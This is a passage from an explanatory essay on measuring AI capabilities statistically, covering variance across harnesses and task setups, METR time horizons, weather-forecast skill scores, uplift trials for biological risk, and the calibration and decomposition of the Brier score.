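and the standard error is its square root. Extra runs in the same setups reduce only the term on the right. As an illustration, take σ_b = 0.2, so that a model with a 50% average typically scores somewhere between 30% and 70% depending on the setup. Take σ_w² = 0.25, the largest variance that a pass-or-fail result can have.

| Setups | Runs in each | Total runs | Standard error |
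|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 0.20 |

Under these assumptions, seven runs in seven different setups are slightly more informative than 100 runs in one. An evaluator with 100 runs in one setup would calculate a standard error of 0.05, a quarter of the true figure, and couldn't detect the underestimate, because data from a single setup can't show differences between setups.

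New setups cost more than repetitions, since an engineer may need days to build a harness and only minutes to rerun it. Survey statisticians face the same trade-off when they decide how many people to interview in each town. The most economical number of runs per setup is

n = (σ_w/σ_b) × √(cost of a setup / cost of a run)

With the values above, σ_w/σ_b is 2.5. If a new setup takes as many resources as 16 runs, the evaluator should make ten runs in each setup. If it takes only as many as a single run, two or three runs per setup are enough.

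The formula assumes that the evaluator draws setups at random from all those that matter, which is hard because nobody has a list of them. The formula also can't account for an error that every setup shares, such as when the model recognises each one as a test.

### Token budgets and harnesses

The 0.2 for σ_b was only an illustration, and real differences between setups can be larger. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on the 32-step company network and a 7-step industrial range, with different token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 of the 32 steps on average with 10 million tokens, and 16 in AISI's later tests with 100 million.

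Someone who ran the model ten times at the lower budget might have seen ten similar scores and felt confident that it usually got stuck after about ten steps. AISI found that performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, with no observed plateau. The result at 100 million tokens may therefore also be too low if an attacker can afford a larger budget, which requires money but no technical skill.

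ARC-AGI-3 gives a cleaner comparison of harnesses. It is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules, and it doesn't test dangerous capabilities. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

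| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the highest reasoning effort, the choice of harness changes the score by 36 points. The harness also changes how much effort matters. In the Standard harness, scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort, but in the Provider Adapter they all lie within about three points of each other. An evaluator who tried all six effort levels only in the Provider Adapter could easily conclude that the model's score hardly depends on the setup.

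OpenAI had seen a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by Sol's low scores, which tripled once it let the model keep its reasoning and compress its conversations. Differences of this size can make comparisons between models misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score in that harness was 62.7%, still far ahead of Sol's, so about 37 of the 92 points between the published figures came from the harness.

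ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The better result matters more for assessing the risk of misuse, since an attacker can use the better harness. The average of the two scores, about 81% at the highest effort, doesn't describe performance under either harness.

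The comparison with weather is weaker here because attackers can try several harnesses and keep the one that works best, while the weather that occurs isn't selected for the damage it does. The upper end of the spread across setups therefore matters more than the average, and it is harder to estimate. If an evaluator has tried four harnesses, a fifth harness of the same general kind has a one-in-five chance of beating them all. An attacker who works at improving a harness will probably have a better chance than that.

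### Starting states, rewordings and graders

A test score can also depend on details that have little to do with the skill the test is meant to measure. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) show this in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They recorded successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld, a well-known test of ordinary computer tasks, and used a script to repeat the same clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen. The script scored 71.1%, slightly more than the model's 70.6%. Replaying them worked because each OSWorld task starts from the same state every time.

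The researchers then built DigiWorld, a set of 15 imitation phone apps in which the stored data, visual theme, opening screen and request details can vary. On DigiWorld, the script scored 6.9% and Claude scored 45.7%. The script would still have looked as capable as the model on OSWorld, however many times the runs were repeated. D'Oro and colleagues also prove that, when the starting state never changes, such a script's expected score equals the chance that the original model succeeds at least once in the recorded runs. Scores that count the best of several attempts can therefore reward memorised solutions.

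DigiWorld also tests how much a model's success depends on such details. Changing only the visual theme, for example from light to dark mode, moved Claude's success rate by 16 percentage points on average, up or down. Changing the details of the request moved it by 19 points. DigiWorld reports that in 20 runs of each configuration, the model failed every time in about 68% of configurations and succeeded every time in about 32%. If so, the 19 repeat runs in each configuration added almost no information.

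There is some reason to doubt those last figures, because the paper reports 7,740 runs per model for 387 scenarios, which is enough for 20 runs in only one configuration of each scenario. If the team instead ran each of 20 configurations once, every configuration would necessarily have scored 0% or 100%, and luck would explain part of the 16-point shift.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives better evidence that results cluster in this way. It reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded about half the time on the mixed tasks, differences between tasks account for two-thirds of the variance in its results. The evaluator would then do better to spend most of its money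 on new tasks than on more runs of the old ones.

Ignoring differences of this kind makes error bars far too narrow. D'Oro and colleagues tested several 95% intervals on simulated data with a known success rate. They calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data and recording how much the average changes. When they resampled only the runs, the intervals contained the true rate 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the scenarios too raised it to 95%. These figures depend on how much variation the simulation contains. In another simulation, the runs-only intervals contained the true rate 60% of the time.

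Models can also be inconsistent across different versions of an easy question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions in families of four close variants. Each family started from a question that people find easy but at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

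Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

Consistency matters in long attacks too. If a model had a 97% chance of completing each of 32 steps and couldn't retry any of them, it would finish the attack only 38% of the time. Models can often retry a failed step, so the real chance of finishing may be much higher.

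When no program can check the answer, the grader also adds variation. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) scored records of AI agents doing research tasks, using ten measures. On four of them, giving the same record to a different judge changed the score more than having the same agent repeat the task. These figures are rough, because only 2 to 12 records per measure went to both judges. An evaluator who makes many runs but uses one judge will miss the variation between judges.

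### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurements show how these sources of variation combine. It summarises a model's ability by a time horizon, which is a task length in human expert time, like AISI's measure for hacking tasks, but set at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. METR gives each model about 230 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with several runs of each. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

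p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length t at which p = 1/2, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

The intervals around these horizons are wide. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR, admitted they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval for the later Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

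METR calculates the intervals by redrawing families of similar tasks, then tasks, then runs, much as D'Oro and colleagues recommend. The choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. In a review of its methods, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the publicly available tasks. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a group of five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

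The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR found that if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. Never failing easy tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Alternative curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, though estimates from reasonable curves mostly stayed within the published intervals.

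*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzes 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with task length. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

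Bootstrapping can't make up for kinds of task that are missing from the set. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the method to questions that the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. The first estimate was 150 minutes. Astra had reached the top of the scale on ten of the shorter benchmarks, so the analysis added ten imaginary longer ones, from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to one hour. The first estimate is well outside that interval, even though the model's runs were the same.

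METR's intervals also don't account for the choice of harness. METR chooses a harness for each model using a small set of practice tasks, then uses it to run every task in the main set six times. Resampling those runs can't show how the model would have done with a different harness. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the difference could be large, although adjusting the harness to each model should help METR avoid the worst cases.

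Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the set contains too many easy tasks, every model's horizon is overestimated. The long-run trend is more reliable still, since it covers models whose horizons range from seconds to hours, and a twofold error makes little difference over such a range. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the horizons of individual models changed, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the same doubling time as before, 196 days.

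By then the best models were reaching the limit of what the tasks could measure. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set, which contained no task longer than 30 hours. Only 19 of the software tasks were estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The upper end of the model's interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve rather than on any task the model attempted.

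It added them in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

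The update also includes work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore a poor guide to how well the same model would do research that depends on judgement.

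## Compared with what? Reference forecasts and skill scores

A score can be stable across runs, harnesses and graders and still be hard to interpret. If 69% of novices who have an AI model manage to keep human cells alive in a laboratory, whether that is alarming depends on how many would have managed without the model. Meteorologists had the same problem in the 1880s, when a forecaster who was right almost 97% of the time would have been right more often by giving the same answer every day.

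### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts, usually for eight hours at a time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets out the results:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
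| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 occasions (28 + 2,680), or 96.6%. According to *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, he was right every time for three months in some districts. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

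Finley's forecasts were still informative. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts but only 0.9% of the others. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad. Compared with never forecasting a tornado, his forecasts produced 28 fewer misses and 72 more false alarms. They were therefore worth having if a miss did more than about 2.6 times (72/28) as much harm as a false alarm.

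Gilbert proposed leaving out the easy cases, in which nobody forecast a tornado and none came. His first measure, now called the threat score, is

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) = 28/123 = 0.23

Gilbert saw that the ratio 28/123 still gives credit for lucky hits. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions would expect 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. Subtracting these expected hits from the top and bottom of the ratio gives (28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8) = 0.22, which meteorologists now call the Gilbert skill score.

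The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined a forecaster who is infallible part of the time and guesses the rest of the time. To produce Finley's table, such a forecaster would have to be infallible 52% of the time. This share equals the proportion of tornadoes forecast minus the proportion of tornado-free occasions that drew a false alarm:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52

The Heidke score, which the mathematician M. H. Doolittle worked out in 1888, almost 40 years before Heidke, corrects accuracy itself for luck. A forecaster who issued Finley's 100 tornado forecasts at random would be right on about 2,655.6 occasions, so Finley's score is

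(2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 0.36

Doolittle thought it was a mistake to average tornado and no-tornado forecasts together, and he did not claim that the number had any scientific value.

Suppose Finley had raised twice as many false alarms without catching any more tornadoes. The scores would react very differently:

| Score | Finley | Twice the false alarms | Never forecasting a tornado |
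|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| Threat score | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Gilbert skill score | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Peirce | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Heidke | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0 |

Peirce's score barely falls, because another 72 false alarms are few compared with 2,752 tornado-free occasions. When events are rare, it mostly rewards catching them. Gilbert's scores penalise a false alarm as heavily as a miss and give no direct credit for correct forecasts of no tornado, which Heidke's score also counts. Peirce's score suits the evaluator if a false alarm about an AI model only leads to a few more weeks of testing, but Gilbert's or Heidke's is more suitable if every alarm means expensive safeguards or a delayed release.

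Capability claims could easily produce a record like Finley's. If few models have crossed a severe threshold, a developer who always announces "not crossed" will usually be right, even without running a test.

### Skill depends on the reference

All three corrections for luck compare the forecasts with something that needs no knowledge of the weather. The general formula for a skill score is

skill = (S − S_ref) / (S_perfect − S_ref)

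where S is the forecasts' score, S_ref is the score of a reference forecast, and S_perfect is the best possible score. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse. If S measures error, a perfect score is zero and the formula becomes

skill = 1 − S/S_ref

S can be the average squared error of temperature forecasts, for example, or the Brier score, which does the same job for stated probabilities.

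The Heidke score is this formula with accuracy as S and random guessing as the reference, and Finley's skill by that score is 0.36. If the reference is "never forecast a tornado" instead, his skill is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752) = −0.86, even though the forecasts and the measure of accuracy are the same.

Meteorologists usually choose climatology or persistence as the reference (Murphy 1992, *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*). Climatology is the long-run frequency or average, often taken over 30 years (US Climate Prediction Center, *Skill Score Explanation*). Persistence means forecasting that the next value will equal the last one. We can compare both, along with random guessing, with the ten days of temperature forecasts in the guide *Forecast verification*. The first day has no previous day to copy, so we use the other nine, on which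 the forecasts' average squared error was 7.1.

| Reference | Its forecast | Average squared error | Skill of the real forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | A random pick from the nine observed temperatures | 55.8 | 0.87 |
| Climatology | 14°C every day | 31.4 | 0.77 |
| Persistence | The previous day's temperature | 27.7 | 0.74 |

Forecasts look better when the reference is easier to beat. Persistence is hard to beat a day ahead but much easier a month ahead, when today's temperature matters less than the season. H. H. Clayton argued in 1889 that people already know the climate they live in, so a forecast has value only if it improves on that knowledge. By this standard, chance is too weak a reference for most purposes. El Niño researchers use a stronger one, a "no skill" statistical model that combines persistence, the recent trend and climatology, and more sophisticated models have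 to beat it.

### What to compare an AI system with

The reference in an AI evaluation can be either a prediction of how a new model will score, made before testing, or a measure of what people could do without the model. Evaluators need to decide which they want, because a new model can score exactly as predicted and still give attackers a great deal of help.

The natural equivalent of a persistence forecast is to predict that a new model will score what the previous one did. OpenAI has used the previous model's rates as a reference in this way. The old model doesn't need to be retested, provided that the harness and tasks haven't changed. But AI models improve so quickly that this forecast is usually too low, so beating it is no surprise. Using the previous model as a safety standard is also risky. If a developer approves every model that is only slightly more capable than its predecessor,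 ten small increases can add up to a large one that nobody assessed. Comparing each new model with the same old one, already judged safe, avoids this.

An extrapolated trend allows for steady improvement, but the evaluator has to choose the trend. METR's estimates of how fast time horizons double have ranged from 196 days over the long run to roughly 3.6 months recently. If a model has a 12-hour horizon, the slower trend predicts about 23 hours for its successor six months later, and the faster one predicts about 38. A measured horizon of 30 hours would be ahead of the slower trend and behind the faster one, so the evaluator should choose the trend before seeing the result. Matching the trend doesn't show that a model is safe, because it may still be the first one able to do something dangerous.

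A weaker control model run through the same test at the same time is in one way a better reference than old scores, because anything that makes the test too easy or too hard affects both models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy despite the extra access that AISI gave the models by mistake, so that access alone can't explain the later models' success. However, a harness may suit one model much better than another, as ARC Prize's scores show, and a very weak control makes almost any model look impressive.

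A control with no ability is still worth including. D'Oro and colleagues' script, which replayed recorded clicks without any input from the screen, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld. It served as a no-skill reference, as Gilbert's "no tornado" forecast did. On multiple-choice tests, the reference is random guessing, which averages 25% on questions with four options. A model that scores 40% on them therefore has a skill of only (40 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.2.

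For some time, human experts were the most useful reference in biology. As long as models scored lower than experts on test questions, developers could use those lower scores to help rule out serious risk. This stopped working in 2025. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), and models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. Some newer results go beyond written questions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents did better than the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work.

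Beating experts doesn't establish that a model helps anyone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a large study from Amazon, shows how much a model's performance against experts can differ from the help it gives people. In the study, 527 people without expert knowledge wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some had an unreleased model, some had only public tools such as a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing how each had been written.

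Expert reviewers rated the model's instructions as at least expert-level in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones, with the other two fields in between. All four fields passed the study's 10% threshold. But the model met the study's main test only in the radiological field. That test required the model to improve both new and revised plans by a statistically significant margin of at least a tenth of the rating scale. A developer who compared the model only with experts would have flagged all four fields instead of one.

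The other three fields failed a strict test, but this doesn't show that the model gave no help in them. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert opinions about what would work. Amazon added safeguards for the radiological field before releasing the model more widely, and Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Uplift trials

The reference in the Amazon study was people with internet access but no AI model. Researchers use "uplift" to mean a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026).

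The difficult part is showing that a result is attributable to the model. If people choose whether to use AI, the users may differ from the non-users in skill or motivation, and those differences could explain the results. A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups are alike on average apart from the model, and researchers can calculate how large a difference luck might still produce.

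Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the laboratory trial that CSIS compared with the study of written protocols. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them all internet access. They randomly assigned 77 to also use the leading models of summer 2025, with the safety filters off, and blocked AI tools for the other 76. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from, and the team had registered the main outcome in advance.

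That outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI access (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access could therefore have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's observed rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Results on smaller steps suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated its success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose that analysis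 after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

In one of the core tasks, growing human cells, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Most of those who succeeded with AI would therefore probably have succeeded without it. Without a control group, a safety team could have taken the 69% as proof that AI makes novices competent at laboratory work.

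Nobody could have accurately estimated the missing reference, the internet group's rate, from general knowledge. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known, including biosecurity experts, virologists, and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median prediction for the internet group was 12%, almost twice the true rate, and the median among virologists was 30%. Compared with a reference of 30%, the AI group's 5.2% would have suggested that the models made novices perform far worse.

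Trials of this kind also have flaws. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Its results therefore describe models that developers had already replaced. They also depend on how well novices use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Someone with months to practise might get more out of the same models.

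The internet-only reference is also becoming artificial, because the researchers had to block the AI summaries that search engines now display and an attacker would still see them. A developer deciding whether to release a new model should arguably compare it with the internet plus the models people can already use. The internet alone is the right reference for a government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed the risk. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, since a new release may add little to a danger that earlier models have already increased.

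### Pooling easy and hard tasks

Even a sensible reference can mislead if it is the same for every case. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands, one warm and one cold, where temperatures vary at random around each island's average. Forecasters can only pick random temperatures from their own island's usual range, so they have no skill, and a verifier who scores each island separately will find none.

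Now suppose the two islands are scored together and the event is a temperature above zero, which happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Over both islands it happens half the time, so random guessing would be right on 50% of days. The forecasters are right on 73%, simply because they usually say "above zero" on the warm island and "below" on the cold one. This gives them a Heidke score of 0.46, and they would appear even more skilled if the two climates were further apart.

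Pooling locations with different climates can also inflate the skill scores of real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 millimetres of rain in a day across the United States. The Gilbert skill score was 0.415 when they put every location into one table. When they grouped locations by how often such rain fell, scored each group and averaged the results, it was about 0.28. The single table gave too much weight to wet regions, where the forecasts were better.

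The same thing can happen when somebody predicts which tasks a new model will solve. Take 100 easy tasks, of which the model solves 90, and 100 hard ones, of which it solves 10. An evaluator who knows nothing else about the model picks 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones at random and predicts success on those. On average, the results will be:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
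| Predicted success, solved | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Predicted success, not solved | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Predicted failure, solved | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Predicted failure, not solved | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Peirce score | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

The evaluator is right on 82% of tasks and has a Peirce score of 0.64, but can't tell which easy tasks the model will fail or which hard ones it will solve. Knowing which tasks are hard is real knowledge, but the evaluator could have learned it from older models, without any insight into the new one. It is easy to mistake this knowledge for insight into the new model when a test suite runs from very short tasks to very long ones, because almost anyone can predict that a model will do better on the short ones.

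Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group of similar cases separately and then averaging the scores, or redefining the event so that it is equally common everywhere. An AI evaluator could group tasks by how often earlier models solved them. For graded tasks, the event could be "scores above the median of earlier models on this task". Small groups produce unstable scores, so the suite needs enough tasks of each difficulty. Hamill and Juras also advise checking that a forecast with no skill scores zero before using a measure, which would have exposed the problem in the example above.

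### New models have no climatology

A critic could reply that this works for weather but not for AI. Thirty years of records describe next winter's weather fairly well because the climate changes slowly. A new AI model has no such record. The success rate of all models over the past three years would be a poor prediction for the next model, because it would mix systems that could barely use a computer with systems that break into company networks.

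The critic is right that no stable base rate exists, and evaluators shouldn't invent one by averaging old scores. They can still compare a forecast with persistence, which requires only the last result, a trend, which requires a few results, or a control group, which requires no history. These references are rougher than climatology, and an evaluator may want to report several.

Having no reference forecast is worse, because nobody can then tell whether the test taught them anything. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy on all 11 completed runs, whereas a persistence forecast based on GPT-5.6 Sol would have predicted failure, so the result was new information. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded 12 times out of 12, as a persistence forecast based on GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Those 12 runs confirmed the forecast but added much less to what people knew about whether such models can break in.

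When a capability is too new to have a previous result, written predictions can serve as the reference. In the laboratory trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, five times the share that did. Parry and colleagues later asked 65 of the forecasters to reconsider their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. After seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

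## Can a stated probability be checked, and how many cases does it take?

If no large human-caused outbreak happens in 2028, nobody will know whether 0.3% or 0.2% was the better estimate. An outbreak wouldn't show which was better either, since it is possible under both estimates. The same is true of larger probabilities. If an evaluator gives a new model a 30% chance of breaking into a test network and the model breaks in, the forecast may still have been right, just as a 10% forecast of rain may be right on a wet day.

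Stated probabilities can be checked across a set of forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, an event with a stated chance of 30% happens in 30% of similar situations (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*). Out of 20 such events, it would be unremarkable for anywhere from two to ten to happen. Out of 100, the range is proportionally narrower, from 21 to 39. Twenty cases are therefore enough to catch an evaluator whose "30%" events happen 70% of the time, but telling 30% from 35% takes hundreds.

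Forecasts with different probabilities can be checked together. If ten claims have probabilities that add up to 3.2, about three should come true, although this check misses errors that cancel out.

Small probabilities take the most cases to check. If an evaluator says 1% every time and is right, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 such events will happen. It takes about 300 cases without an event before there is good reason to think 1% was too high.

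These counts assume that the cases are independent, but capability claims often aren't. If 50 claims all come from tests run in one harness, a single flaw in it could make most of them wrong. When every pair of cases has correlation ρ, *n* cases are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 claims are worth between eight and nine independent ones.

### The Brier score and its three parts

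Meteorologists usually score probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

B = average of (p − y)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honesty. Someone who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* can expect a score of

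q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. The forecaster who thinks the chance of snow is 30% but announces 60% should expect a score of 0.30 instead of 0.21. Scores with this property are called proper. The average absolute error isn't proper, because the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for honestly saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, use the word "hedging" for adjusting a forecast to suit the scoring rule.

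Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score has three parts. Suppose that evaluators make 100 claims about what models will do:

| Stated probability | Claims | Came true | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

The squared error is 0.64 for each of the 30 surprises (a 20% claim that came true or an 80% claim that didn't) and 0.04 for each of the other 70 claims. The Brier score is the average of these errors, 0.22.

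To split it, take all the claims with the same stated probability P, and let *f* be the share that came true. By the same algebra as before, their average squared error is

(P − f)² + f(1 − f)

The term (P − f)² measures the gap between what the evaluators said and what happened. Its average over all the claims is called reliability, and here it is 0.01. The name is confusing because a lower number means more reliable forecasts.

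The term f(1 − f) is the variation left among claims with the same stated probability, and it averages 0.21. If we ignore the stated probabilities and treat all 100 claims as one group, half came true, so the variation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is the uncertainty. Sorting the claims into a 20% group and an 80% group reduced the variation by 0.04, and this reduction is the resolution. It equals the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall frequency of 50%. Putting the parts together,

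Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22

Climatology, which here means saying 50% every time, would score 0.25. The evaluators' skill against it is 1 − 0.22/0.25 = 0.12.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a quicker way to get the same numbers. The claims score 0.22 as stated and 0.21 after the true frequencies of 30% and 70% replace the stated 20% and 80%. The difference is the reliability. The gap between climatology's 0.25 and the corrected claims' 0.21 is the resolution. The method also works with other scores and other reference forecasts. The choice of reference matters here too. In forecasts of European summer temperatures, which have been rising, switching the reference from climatology to persistence cut the measured resolution almost in half.

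A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Reliable forecasts lie on the diagonal. The evaluators' two points (20% stated, 30% observed; 80% stated, 70% observed) form a line flatter than the diagonal, which is typical of overconfidence. A horizontal line would mean no resolution.

These evaluators could be overconfident or just unlucky. If their probabilities had been right, they would have had 30 or more surprises in 100 claims only about 1% of the time. Either group of 50 alone would be weaker evidence, since 15 or more surprises would happen 6% of the time even with correct probabilities.

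Splitting a small record into many groups makes chance variation look like miscalibration. If the evaluators had instead made ten perfectly calibrated claims at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%, their reliability term would still average 0.017, worse than the 0.01 of the overconfident evaluators. With one claim in each group, every frequency is 0% or 100%, so the resolution looks perfect whatever the evaluators knew. Anyone with only a hundred claims should therefore use a few round probabilities.

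### Reliable but useless forecasts

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly reliable over any even number of days, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. The second forecaster has no resolution and doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

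Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. An evaluator could also look calibrated by taking the rate at which past models crossed some threshold and stating it as the probability for every new model, if that rate held steady. Foster and Hart conclude that we should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

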